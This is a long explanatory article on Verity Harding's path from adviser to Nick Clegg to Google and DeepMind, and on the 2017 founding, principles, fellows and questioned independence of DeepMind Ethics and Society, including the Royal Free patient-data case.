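# Verity Harding at DeepMind: public policy and the founding of DeepMind Ethics and Society

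## From Nick Clegg's office to Google and DeepMind

Verity Harding is a British specialist in technology policy and was the first global head of policy at DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. Until 2013 she advised Nick Clegg, the Deputy Prime Minister in Britain's coalition government. That summer she joined Google's public policy staff in London, and in 2016 she moved to DeepMind, which Google owned. In October 2017 she and a colleague, Sean Legassick, launched DeepMind Ethics and Society, a unit inside the company for research on the social effects of AI.

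Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build programs that learn many different tasks from experience. Google bought the company in 2014. DeepMind became widely known in March 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups, to form Google DeepMind.

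A public policy lead runs a company's dealings with governments, legislators and international bodies, including lobbying. The Centre for Science and Policy's profile *Katie O'Donovan* describes one Google UK public policy manager as handling digital skills programmes, the company's policy on Brexit and its contacts with the government on the digital economy. A policy lead works for the company's interests, but an ethics unit is supposed to be able to question them. It therefore matters what work Harding had done before she helped to start one.

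### Adviser to the Deputy Prime Minister

Special advisers in Britain are political appointees, exempt from the rule that permanent civil servants must serve ministers of any party and keep out of party politics. They can argue for the party's line, brief journalists and bargain with other ministers' advisers. This bargaining mattered in the 2010 to 2015 coalition because Clegg led the smaller party, the Liberal Democrats, while Conservatives headed both the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice.

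Harding had a first-class degree in modern history from Oxford and had held a fellowship at Harvard, according to Jesus College, Cambridge, in its profile *Verity Harding*. She covered home affairs and justice for Clegg. The Bennett School of Public Policy's profile, also titled *Verity Harding*, describes the work as focused on national security. The two accounts differ in emphasis but are broadly compatible, since the Home Office is responsible for counter-terrorism.

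Her brief also included equal marriage. Lynne Featherstone, a Liberal Democrat minister, had opened the government's consultation on marriage for same-sex couples in 2012, and the bill became law in July 2013, two months after Harding left. It is hard to say how much Harding contributed, because advisers work through their ministers and put their names to few documents.

### The terms of the move to Google

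For two years after leaving government, a special adviser needed permission to take a new job. The application went to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), an independent body dating from 1975, and the senior official of the adviser's old department then made the decision. (ACOBA no longer exists. The government abolished it in October 2025 and split its work between the Civil Service Commission and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards, as PublicTechnology reported in *Former top officials including GCDO Potter cleared for post-government jobs* (2025).)

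ACOBA described the two risks the rules addressed in its *Fifteenth Annual Report* (2014). A job might look like a reward for past favours, or an employer might gain an improper advantage by hiring someone who knew about its competitors or forthcoming policy. ACOBA weighed these risks against the public interest in letting people with experience of government move into business.

Harding left government in May 2013 and started at Google in July. ACOBA (2013) published its letter on 30 June, naming the post as Public Policy Manager, Google UK. In her last two years of service, the committee found, she had had no official or contractual dealings with Google and had seen no commercially sensitive information about its competitors. The Permanent Secretary of the Cabinet Office accepted its advice to approve the job on two conditions:

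- Harding was not to draw on privileged information from her time as a special adviser.
- For one year from her last day of service, she was not to take part personally in lobbying ministers or Crown servants, including special advisers, for Google, its parent company or its clients.

ACOBA attached conditions to every clearance it gave former Crown servants that year, but the length of Harding's ban was unusual. At least four other special advisers in the same annual report got two-year bans. One was Joanne Foster, who left Clegg's office for a public relations firm, in a job that ACOBA thought unlikely to involve government. Another, Adam Smith, had worked on gambling regulation at the culture department. He became head of external affairs at the bookmaker Paddy Power more than a year after leaving, and still got a two-year ban, counted like Harding's from his last day of service.

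ACOBA gave no reason for the shorter period in Harding's entry. The committee had to keep its restrictions proportionate because the law on restraint of trade limits what anyone can impose on a former employee, and a two-year lobbying ban would have removed a large part of a public policy manager's work. But the same could be said of Smith's job. ACOBA also recorded that Foster had not helped to develop any policy that could affect her new employer. Oddly, it recorded no such finding for Harding, whose government brief covered policing and security, subjects on which Google had a good deal to lose.

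The ban was also narrow. ACOBA defined lobbying as communicating with government to influence a decision or policy in the employer's interest. Contact with Members of Parliament outside government did not count, and the two conditions did not stop Harding from advising colleagues on how to approach her old department. ACOBA also had no power to check that people followed its advice.

### Extremism, encryption and government access to data

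Harding's first traceable public work for Google took place during the year of the ban. On 13 March 2014, Google and the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee held an event at YouTube's London studio, according to the committee's *Joint seminar with Google* (2014). YouTube creators gave a presentation, and a panel then discussed counter-terrorism and foreign fighters. Working with the committee was not lobbying under ACOBA's definition, because the committee is part of Parliament.

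Harding wrote about the event in *Combating online hate speech* (2014), a post on Google's European policy blog. It was published on 26 March, according to *Google* (Weiss, 2014), a news item on the trade site eWeek. Harding argued that the best answer to hateful and extremist material may be "positive counterspeech", videos and campaigns that argue the opposing case. In her view, people drawn to extremism will meet other opinions on open platforms such as YouTube but not in closed jihadist chat rooms. She accepted that removing violent material remained essential, but thought counter-messages had received too little attention.

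Her main example was "It Gets Better", a campaign to support young gay people that began with one homemade video and led to a British single that, by her account, had more than 50 million views. The view count is evidence that the campaign reached many people, but not that such videos change the minds of people whom extremists are recruiting, a different audience that is harder to persuade. The argument also suited Google, because counterspeech leaves the platform open and requires less of its owner than removing content does.

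Parts of Harding's post match almost word for word a statement issued twelve days earlier by Keith Vaz, the Labour MP who chaired the committee that scrutinised the company. Both texts call the internet a tool of radicalisation and urge people to seize it as a force for (or "of") good. Harding credited one of the shared sentences to a participant in London and gave the others as her own. It is not known who wrote them first.

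The agreement did not last. In February 2016 the Home Affairs Committee questioned Anthony House, Google's head of public policy strategy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, about extremism (*Oral evidence*, 2016). That August, Vaz accused Google, Facebook and Twitter of shifting responsibility onto others, in a statement that Wired-Gov reposted as *Internet giants "consciously failing" to tackle extremism on the web*.

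After Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American and British interception in 2013, Clegg, Harding's former employer, commissioned an independent review of surveillance from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. He announced it on 4 March 2014, and the panel reported in RUSI's *A Democratic Licence to Operate* (2015). RUSI listed Harding among its witnesses. She attended a round-table on 23 October 2014 with Richard Salgado, Google's director for law enforcement and information security. She returned on 10 February 2015 with policy staff from Yahoo, Twitter and Facebook, and RUSI listed them together as part of an industry group called Reform Government Surveillance.

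By then her lobbying ban had expired. The panel also gave Apple its own round-table and heard from privacy campaigners, police and the intelligence agencies, so the access was not special treatment. RUSI published the names of attendees but not what each of them argued, though a post on Google's European blog shows the company's position at the time. Google (2015) reported that it handed over information in response to more than 65 per cent of government requests, denied that any government had "backdoor" access to its systems, and defended encryption because it obliges governments to go through legal channels.

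The panel recommended that the agencies keep their power to collect communications in bulk, with stronger safeguards, and that judges have a larger part in authorising warrants. It also proposed an advisory council whose duties would include handling companies' complaints about government demands they thought unreasonable. RUSI directly connected discussions with companies and civil liberties groups to one recommendation, that a new law should clearly distinguish the content of a message from the data about who sent it, when and where. Google was one of several companies in those discussions, so this is weak evidence of Harding's own influence. According to RUSI, the review informed the government's thinking on the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

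ACOBA's letter, Harding's own blog post and both of RUSI's entries describe her as a public policy manager for the UK. Several later biographies, including the University of Cambridge's, call her Head of Security Policy for Google in Europe, and some accounts date that title to 2013. If she did hold that title, she took it up after February 2015 and had it for perhaps a year.

### What a company gains by hiring from government

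Google routinely hired people from government. In January 2016 it made Caroline Atkinson, a former White House adviser on economics and security, its global head of public policy. According to Fortune (2016), such an insider could help shape policy and ward off investigations. When Clegg joined Facebook in 2018, commentators similarly said the company had hired him because it needed more influence in Brussels, according to Pawinska Sims (2018).

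DeepMind did the same. In September 2016 ACOBA considered the case of Will Cavendish, a senior health official who wanted to become DeepMind's director of strategy when the company had contracts with two National Health Service hospitals. In its *Business appointment application* (2016), ACOBA banned him from lobbying for two years and from advising DeepMind on bids relating to the Department of Health for one year. The committee added that a wait of up to six months would have been appropriate if he had come straight from the department. Harding's move to DeepMind that year needed no approval because the rules covered only the first two years after government service, and her two years had ended in May 2015.

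There is a reasonable case for such hiring, since a laboratory full of scientists may have little idea how laws get made, and officials benefit from talking to someone who understands both sides. The worry is that former insiders sell access, or that people still in office go easy on a future employer. There is no sign that Harding did either. Clegg left office in 2015, so by the time she reached DeepMind her personal contacts had probably lost much of their value, but her knowledge of how ministers and departments reach decisions was still useful.

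The safeguards were still weak. MPs on the Public Administration Select Committee criticised the appointment rules in July 2012 and complained in March 2014, in *The failure of the Cabinet Office to respond to our Report*, that they had received no answer. ACOBA's later conditions suggest a gap in Harding's 2013 terms, which had no clause on using government contacts. When Lord Booth-Smith, a former Downing Street chief of staff, joined the AI company Anthropic, ACOBA's *Advice letter* barred him for two years from lobbying and from using his government contacts, directly or indirectly, to influence policy.

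### The Partnership on AI and the OECD

At DeepMind, Harding's work shifted from existing laws to a technology for which governments had few rules. One of the first results was the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that studies and recommends good practice. The University of Cambridge and the Royal Television Society's *Verity Harding* both credit her with co-founding it, in sentences that also give the date 2017 and are so similar that they count as one source. That date is correct for the ethics unit, which both sentences mention first, but Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership in September 2016. In 2017, Apple joined and the Partnership completed its first board.

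The claim that Harding "co-founded" the Partnership also needs care, because companies founded it and DeepMind's seat on the first board went to Suleyman. Harding may well have done much of the negotiating, as a head of policy would, but the biographies do not describe her part or give the month she started at DeepMind. Her later roles are clearer. Jesus College, Cambridge, names her as the Partnership's treasurer, and from 2018 she co-chaired its working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI with Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and an outside fellow of the ethics unit.

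The group's members contributed to the Partnership's April 2019 report on software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The report set out ten requirements for such tools, on matters such as bias in the data and the training of the people who use them, and concluded that existing tools largely failed to meet them. This was pointed criticism from a body that technology companies had set up, although the tools were not DeepMind's products. Partnership staff wrote the report with many member organisations, so Harding can take credit for helping to run the group but not for the text.

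The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, convened its expert group on AI in 2018. Harding's biographies use the name of a later body, the OECD's Network of AI Experts, for this group. More than fifty people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups worked on draft principles until early 2019. Member governments adopted the final version that May, and the G20 group of large economies endorsed principles based on it in June.

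Under the principles, AI should benefit people, respect human rights and the rule of law, be open enough for people to challenge its results, and work safely, and someone should be accountable for it. The principles are not legally binding, but they were the first on AI that governments had agreed among themselves. Harding was one of the fifty-odd experts in the group, and government delegates settled the wording after the group had finished, so no particular principle can be traced to her.

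## How the ethics unit was designed

DeepMind Ethics and Society was a smaller project than the Partnership on AI or the OECD principles, which were attempts to agree on good practice among many companies and countries. Harding led the unit with Legassick and had far more say in it than in those efforts. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, the post that announced the unit on 3 October 2017, Legassick and Harding (2017) argued that technology is "not value neutral" and that the people who develop it must take responsibility for its effects on society.

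### Two aims

Legassick and Harding gave the unit a "dual aim": to help the people who build AI apply ethics in their daily work, and to help society foresee and steer AI's effects.

Helping technologists means advising DeepMind's own researchers during a project, while they can still change it easily. An adviser has to understand the technical work, see it before publication and have the trust of the people doing it. A later DeepMind job advert, *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, describes one such role. The bioethicist would analyse the benefits and risks of life sciences research, make recommendations to the teams and help put measures in place to reduce those risks.

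Helping society takes economists, lawyers and social scientists who can study how AI affects areas such as employment and the courts. They can do much of this from public data, with little access to the laboratory. But they need to be free to publish, and readers need to believe that the company has not shaped the results.

The two aims can conflict. Engineers may speak less freely to an ethicist who might write about their project, and an ethicist who knows about unreleased work has to keep some of it secret. DeepMind could have picked one aim, roughly as Microsoft had in July 2017 with Aether, a company-wide advisory panel on AI that TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) describes. The argument for combining the aims is that people who study the social effects of AI do better work if they know what laboratories are about to build.

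Reports of the launch emphasized different roles for the unit. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) predicted that it would write ethical guidelines for DeepMind's own work. The Verge's *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* (2017) described a group that would publish research on subjects such as bias in AI and the economic impact of automation. Legassick and Harding did not say the unit could delay or stop a project, so its influence inside the company would depend on persuasion.

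### "Meaningful human control"

The launch post starts from the premise that all AI applications should remain under "meaningful human control" and serve socially beneficial purposes. The phrase came from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners wanted a person to remain responsible for each attack. Shortly before the launch, Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who sponsored the unit, joined more than a hundred other technology leaders in writing to the United Nations to call for a ban on these weapons, IBTimes UK reported.

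Control is harder to define for everyday software. Tom's Hardware's *DeepMind Will Research How To Keep AI Under Control, For Society's Benefit* gives the example of traffic lights, which there would be no point in automating if a person had to approve every change from red to green. Medicine is less clear-cut. A hospital might at first have staff approve everything an AI system prescribes, then twenty years later let it hand out 95 per cent of medicines unsupervised. If a bug or a hacker then made it hand out the wrong ones, staff who had seen it work thousands of times might not notice.

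"Human control" could mean that someone approves each decision, that someone watches and can step in, or that people set the rules beforehand and check the results. "Meaningful" presumably rules out a supervisor who approves everything unread, but it does not settle which of these arrangements is enough. Legassick and Harding accepted that working out what the premise meant in practice would take research.

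They shared this subject with DeepMind's technical safety team. In December, DeepMind (2017) said that team was already established and was developing ways to keep future systems under meaningful human control. Making a system stop reliably when told to is an engineering problem, but an ethics unit has to consider who should have the right to stop it and in what circumstances.

Starting from this premise meant taking for granted that DeepMind would go on building powerful AI and asking how to do so well, which left less room to ask whether a particular system should exist. DeepMind did rule out certain uses in *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, a later page on its safety and ethics work, which gave the company's public pledges against lethal autonomous weapons as the example.

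### Inside the company or outside it

DeepMind could also have left the work to an outside body such as the Partnership on AI, which it had already joined. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, had presented the Partnership as part of a search for new models of "open collaboration and accountability". But the Partnership's members compete with one another, and none was likely to share unfinished research with it.

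A public body was another possibility. In 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee proposed a standing commission to examine the social, ethical and legal implications of AI. Around the time DeepMind launched its unit, Antony Walker of techUK, a technology trade association, suggested an institution modelled on the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that examines ethical questions in biology and medicine. The Council responded to both developments in *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence*. It expected DeepMind's unit to be an important source of knowledge, but thought a unit inside the company would lack the independence needed to build public confidence.

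That is a strong objection to relying on the unit for oversight, but less so to having it at all. DeepMind could not have created a commission by itself, and a commission would have no automatic right to see a private laboratory's research. An in-house unit could start at once and work near the researchers, though it could still lose that access. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that critics feared such a loss when Google decided in 2026 to move its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind.

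### Five principles

Legassick and Harding drew up five principles for the unit together with its outside fellows, other academics and civil society groups. Science Trends' *Google's DeepMind launches AI ethics research unit* has the fullest summary of them, and Tom's Hardware adds some detail:

- Social benefit: AI should serve the good of societies and the environment worldwide, and the unit's research should look for ways to improve people's lives and make societies fairer.
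- Rigorous and evidence-based: the unit will open its research to peer review, in which other specialists criticise the work.
- Transparent and open: the unit will be open about its partners and projects. It will attach no restrictions to its grants, will not try to influence the results of studies it commissions, and will disclose any funding it has given to outside researchers it works with.
- Diverse and interdisciplinary: the unit will bring in people from many disciplines and with different points of view, including from outside technology.
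- Collaborative and inclusive: the unit will support public and academic discussion of AI, so that people outside the field can contribute.

The principle on openness is the most demanding because outsiders can tell when the unit breaks it. If a professor publishes a study with DeepMind's staff and the study doesn't mention a grant from DeepMind, the unit has violated the principle. A similar test for social benefit is hard to imagine, since the unit could claim that almost any project passes.

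Unrestricted grants solve only part of the problem of company funding. Researchers decide what to study and conclude, but DeepMind still chooses who gets a grant, so anyone hoping for a second one has a reason to soften criticism of the company. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) reported that Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch objected to a company funding research into the ethics of a technology from which it hoped to profit. DeepMind could have addressed more of this objection by giving the money to an independent funder to distribute, but it would have lost its say over the topics.

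The principles were mostly about how the unit would do research. None of them required DeepMind to act on the findings, or even to reply to them.

### Six research themes

The unit divided its work into six themes. The example questions in this table come from the launch coverage and related writing of the time, and are not the unit's own wording.

| Theme | A question it raises |
|---|---|
| Privacy, transparency and fairness | Can software discriminate by race if nobody has told it anyone's race? |
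| Economic impact | Will AI narrow economic inequality or widen it? |
| Governance and accountability | Should a standing commission advise the government on regulating AI? |
| Managing AI risk | How would hospital staff notice a fault in a system they had learned to trust? |
| AI morality and values | What should a driverless car do when it cannot avoid an accident? |
| AI and the world's challenges | Could the AI methods that cut cooling costs in Google's data centres by 40 per cent save energy elsewhere? |

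A program may treat racial groups differently without anyone intending it, because the quality of the houses or schools in a person's area can act as a proxy for race, according to Science Trends. Legassick and Harding cited a ProPublica investigation, led by the journalist Julia Angwin, into a tool for predicting reoffending, of the kind that the Partnership on AI later criticised. Among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the software had rated black people as likely to do so almost twice as often as white people.

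Suleyman left the economic question open in *In 2018, AI will gain a moral compass*. He thought AI could help to overcome inequality, or make it worse if only some people shared in the benefits. Nick_Robinson, a commenter on an online forum, noted from the unit's web page that its AI risk theme covered both misuse and unintended consequences. These call for different remedies, because a company can try to keep a tool away from people who would misuse it, but that does not fix a fault its own engineers have missed.

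Six themes were a lot for a new team of eight, which had little more than one person for each. Even at its planned size, the unit would have had only about four people per theme. It could have concentrated on two or three subjects on which DeepMind had unusual knowledge, such as managing AI risk. Breadth made more sense if outsiders did much of the research, and the founders planned to fund other people's work. They also planned partnerships with academic groups studying similar questions, according to IBTimes UK.

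### Staff, leaders and sponsor

DeepMind had been preparing the unit for 18 months, according to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017). That puts the start around April 2016, more than a year before Britain's data protection regulator ruled against a hospital data project involving DeepMind. The unit was therefore not simply a reaction to that ruling, although its launch was conveniently timed.

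Most reports said the unit had eight staff at its launch. Science Trends said six, possibly confusing them with the six fellows, and listed ethics, law and philosophy among their backgrounds. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, joined that year to anticipate the ethical consequences of what DeepMind's engineers were building, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*.

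The plan was for the unit to grow to about 25 people within a year. This was fast growth but a small expense for DeepMind. VentureBeat's *Alphabet's DeepMind sets up ethics and society unit* reported that the company's wage bill rose from £54 million in 2015 to £164 million in 2016. At £200,000 per person a year, which is probably too high, 25 people would have cost £5 million, or about 3 per cent of the 2016 bill.

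According to AI Business, Legassick had been a policy adviser to DeepMind. The Register's *DeepMind now has an ethics unit* calls him a technology consultant. Neither he nor Harding came to the job from academic ethics. A professor might have given the unit more standing among researchers and more distance from the company's lobbying, but would have had to learn how DeepMind worked and whom to persuade. The two leaders did not publicly explain how they divided the work.

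It is also unclear whether Harding gave up her policy job to lead the unit. AI Business described her at the launch as a former policy manager at DeepMind, but her own biographies present her as founding the unit while she was global head of policy. If she held both posts, she argued DeepMind's case to governments while also leading its research on how society should govern AI.

Suleyman was the unit's advocate among DeepMind's leaders and its main spokesman in the press. He had once worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. In remarks to Wired, quoted by Silicon Republic, he said he wanted AI systems to be "most respectful of human rights" and of equality law. Some accounts credit him with setting up the unit, while Harding's biographies name her as a co-founder. Both may be right, since a new team needs a senior executive to fund and authorize it as well as people to design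 and run it.

Suleyman also headed applied AI, the division that put DeepMind's research to use in Google's products and in hospitals. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022) recorded an address for the unit's web page that appears to be in the "applied" section of DeepMind's site, which is weak evidence that the unit belonged to his division. If it did, it was close to the projects most likely to affect the public, and it depended on the executive responsible for them. Suleyman predicted that people would ask "Isn't this just in-housing" and said he respected their scepticism.

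### Promises that outsiders could check

Four of the commitments made at the launch are specific enough to test. The staffing target of 25 must have meant employees, because SiliconANGLE reported a plan to triple the headcount of eight, although AI Business mentions employees and fellows together before giving the figure, which could suggest that fellows counted too. The Verge reported that the first research was due in early 2018, and The Register reported that all of the unit's research would go online. Outsiders can check that last promise only in part, because they can see what the unit published but not what it finished and held back. The promise also did not clearly cover the unit's advice to colleagues, though giving that advice was the unit's first aim.

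| Promise | What would show that the unit kept it |
|---|---|
| Grow from eight staff to about 25 within a year | Around 25 employees by October 2018, not counting the fellows |
| Begin publishing in early 2018 | Research by the unit's own staff in the first months of that year |
| Publish all research online | A public copy of every study the unit completed |
| Disclose funding | Public information on partners and grants, and a statement in joint work whenever an outside researcher had received the unit's money |

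## The outside fellows and the question of independence

Most of the launch promises concerned the unit's own staff and research. For outside criticism, the unit had six unpaid fellows who were not DeepMind employees, according to Futurism's *A World Leader in AI Just Established an Ethics Committee*.

### The six fellows

The posts in this table come mainly from the launch reports by Silicon Republic, Science Trends and Gizmodo Australia. DeepMind does not appear to have assigned fellows to particular themes, so the last column is an inference from their expertise.

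| Fellow | Post in 2017 | Expertise | Closest themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Professor at Oxford, director of the Future of Humanity Institute | Existential risk, superintelligence, ethics of human enhancement | Managing AI risk; AI morality and values |
| Diane Coyle | Economist at the University of Manchester | Economics of technology | Economic impact |
| Edward Felten | Computer scientist at Princeton | Computer security, privacy, technology policy | Privacy, transparency and fairness; governance and accountability |
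| Christiana Figueres | Convener of Mission 2020, a climate campaign | International climate policy | AI and the world's challenges; governance and accountability |
| James Manyika | Chair of the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm | Automation, jobs and productivity | Economic impact |
| Jeffrey Sachs | Economist at Columbia University | Economic development | AI and the world's challenges; economic impact |

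Some of the fellows' backgrounds closely matched the unit's work. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Manyika had a doctorate in AI and robotics and had published a study of automation and employment in January 2017, according to McKinsey's *James Manyika*. Figueres had led the United Nations climate secretariat during the negotiations for the Paris Agreement. She was not an AI specialist, but that experience was useful to a unit interested in how countries might govern a technology together.

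Three of the six fellows worked mainly on economics, so the unit had plenty of advice on jobs and growth. It had less on law and medicine, although DeepMind's most controversial project involved hospital records. None of the fellows held a post with a group representing patients or workers.

### What the job covered

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics quoted DeepMind as wanting the fellows to provide "oversight, critical feedback and guidance" on the unit's research strategy and programme of work. In the launch post, Legassick and Harding used the weaker phrase "advice and guidance". Both versions limited the fellows' role to the unit's research. A fellow could tell the unit that it was neglecting employment or that a study was badly designed, but the role did not cover DeepMind's products or contracts, such as whether to sign an agreement with a hospital.

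There is no evidence that the fellows had any power over products, budgets or appointments. It is unclear how often they met or whether the unit had to respond to their advice. They had some informal power, because a well-known adviser resigning in protest would have embarrassed DeepMind. But they would first have had to learn of a problem, and DeepMind did not publicly promise them access to its projects.

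Science Trends mistakenly reported that another panel, whose members included Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet, and Mike Bracken, a former head of digital services in the British government, would review the unit's conclusions. Horton and Bracken belonged to a panel that reviewed DeepMind Health, the company's health care division, and had no role in the ethics unit.

### The secret ethics board

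DeepMind already had a poor record of openness about its ethics advisers. When Google bought the company in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. The companies did not confirm the agreement when they announced the sale. Hurn (2017) writes in a Guardian article, *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, that the public learned of the board through a leak to The Information, a technology news site.

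The lack of information encouraged speculation. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, published within two weeks of the sale, the philosophers Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what worried DeepMind enough to insist on a board. They could not tell whether the board was a basic precaution or a desperate attempt to prevent human extinction, and they noted that Google might simply want a better search engine.

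Senior DeepMind staff later confirmed that the board existed and offered it as proof that the company was trying to lead on ethics, but they would not name its members or describe its discussions. According to a longer extract from the article in the blog post *deep mind* (2018), the Guardian asked about the board several times in three years and got one answer on the record. Reports differed on whether the board had met. Silicon Republic wrote that it had met in early 2016, but Gizmodo Australia quoted the Guardian as calling this a mystery in October 2017.

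Keeping such a board secret may let its members discuss unreleased technology more freely and protect them from lobbying. But outsiders cannot check whether the members have conflicts of interest, or even whether the board does anything. The new unit named its fellows, so the public could at least ask about their interests.

According to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*, Suleyman told Wired UK at the unit's launch that the board dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. People then expected such AI to be 10 to 30 years away. DeepMind Health had had its own panel of nine outside experts since February 2016. This left it unclear who, if anyone, was supposed to review DeepMind's other current products.

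### The Royal Free case

The Royal Free case gave critics a concrete reason to worry about those products. On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust, which runs a London hospital, signed an agreement with Google UK, an affiliate of DeepMind. DeepMind would process about 1.6 million partial patient records, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. The records included identifiable information about people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. The trust supplied them for tests of Streams, an app for detecting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

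New Scientist exposed the extent of the data sharing in 2016, and Futurism dates the criticism to May of that year. DeepMind began planning the ethics unit at about the same time, so the criticism may well have influenced it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, announced in a press release on 3 July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not adequately told patients that the test would use their data (WiredGov, *Royal Free*, 2017). HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) reports that the ICO found breaches of at least four of the Act's eight principles. The trust had to sign an undertaking to change its practices. The trust and DeepMind also agreed to an outside audit, with the results going to the ICO.

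The ICO ruled against the hospital trust, not DeepMind. Science|Business' *UK regulator faults sharing of patient data in Google trial* (2017) reported that the ICO took no action against Google. It could have imposed a fine but chose not to, according to The Irish Times' *UK health authority broke law in giving patient data to Google DeepMind*. The audit left some questions open, and in August 2018, a month after the trust published the audit report, the ICO (2018) asked the National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of health data in England, for her views on how the report had treated patient confidentiality.

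DeepMind still shared responsibility in the ordinary sense, since it had accepted the records. Google had promised an ethics board more than a year before the agreement, and DeepMind set up the health panel months after it. A group like the fellows probably would not have prevented the problem, because hospital contracts were not part of their job.

### The objections and DeepMind's replies

Given this history, critics doubted that DeepMind could supervise itself. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics questioned the unit's independence in a post that named Bostrom and quoted the fellows' job description, so it evidently thought outside advisers were not enough. It expected independent advice to come instead from the Royal Society and the British Academy, working with partners such as the Nuffield Foundation. The Council disclosed in the post that the foundation helps to fund it, so it was not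 entirely disinterested.

Legassick and Harding had described the fellows as "independent thinkers" and hoped the unit would challenge assumptions, including DeepMind's own. This only partly answers the question of independence, because someone with strong views of her own can still depend on a company for information and for her place on its panel. Google's staff had a similar worry about its AI responsibility team when the 2026 move brought the team closer to the company's lobbyists, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

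Quartz objected that there was no sign the unit would examine DeepMind's own work. It was also unimpressed by the wider fashion for corporate ethics, and complained that the Partnership on AI had done little since May 2017 except retweet its board members. The unit's first aim, to help technologists apply ethics, is a reasonable reply to the first objection. DeepMind later wrote on its Safety and Ethics page that its ethicists worked closely with its AI researchers to find ways to reduce risk. SiliconANGLE also thought an in-house team could steer the company away from misusing its technology.

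But Quartz and SiliconANGLE could both be right, because private advice might improve a product without the public being able to tell. The unit could have answered Quartz more convincingly by publishing a critical study of one of DeepMind's systems.

According to Silicon Republic, Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch objected to DeepMind funding the research and wanted the company to name the members of the ethics board or explain why it would not. The promise of unrestricted grants partly answered her objection about funding, but Suleyman described the board's subject without naming its members.

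Suleyman replied more generally to sceptics, in remarks quoted by Science Trends, that he shared their concerns. He thought he might look back after a year and find that parts of the arrangement were wrong, as he had with the DeepMind Health reviewers. His reply was candid, but it did not explain what would keep the research impartial in the meantime.

Even completely independent advice is of little use if the company ignores it. Gizmodo Australia imagined the unit advising against AI in an area that Google expected to be profitable, or recommending limits that made its products less useful. The unit's principles left DeepMind free to ignore such advice. The fellows do not appear to have answered any of these objections publicly.

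### Five tests of independence

A fairer test of the arrangement is who pays, who appoints the fellows, who may publish, who sees the products and who can stop a product.

DeepMind paid for the unit, but the fellows received no salary from it, so they had less reason to please the company. They also had demanding jobs elsewhere and probably had little time for the work. It is unclear whether the unit gave money to the fellows' employers. Four of the six fellows worked at universities, and DeepMind later reported unrestricted grants to several universities on a page that did not name them.

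DeepMind presumably also chose the fellows, since it described no outside selection process. It is unknown how long their terms were or whether the company could dismiss them. The DeepMind Health panel shows why these details matter. Its members had a more specific job than the fellows, reviewing the company's work with the NHS, yet Google disbanded the panel in 2019, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. Less than a month earlier, Google had also cancelled a planned advisory council on technology after critics objected to some of its members.

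The evidence for the fellows' independence is mixed when it comes to publication. The unit promised to put its research online, and the academics among the fellows had their own careers and outlets. But DeepMind did not promise to publish the fellows' advice, and it is unknown whether they signed confidentiality agreements. Outsiders therefore could not tell when the unit had rejected a fellow's criticism.

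It is unknown whether the fellows had access to products. The unit's staff were better placed to learn about them, because advising researchers during a project requires some knowledge of it. Neither group is known to have had the power to stop a product. DeepMind's and Google's executives kept that decision, subject to the law. The ICO could demand an undertaking from the Royal Free, a power the fellows did not have.

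The fellows were a sensible panel for advising on research but a weak check on the company. DeepMind could have strengthened that check without giving them a veto, for example by publishing their terms and letting them report each year on what they had seen and what advice the unit had rejected.

### James Manyika's move to Google

An adviser's independence can also change over time. In January 2022, a little over four years after the unit's launch, DeepMind's owner, Google, appointed one of the unit's outside advisers, Manyika, as its first senior vice president of technology and society. Engadget's *Google's new senior VP will explore technology's impact on society* reported that he would help shape the company's views on subjects including AI and the future of work. Karombo (2022), in *Zimbabwean James Manyika to head up Google's tech dept*, wrote that he would report to Sundar Pichai,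 the head of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

It is unclear whether his fellowship had ended by then. Aspen Ideas' *James Manyika*, written while he still chaired the McKinsey Global Institute, calls him a DeepMind fellow. McKinsey's profile, which gives his position as of January 2022, mentions both the Google job and the fellowship, but it lists the fellowship among honours to which he "has been elected", which could include past ones. Lever for Change's *James Manyika*, an undated biography from after the move, describes the fellowship in the present tense.

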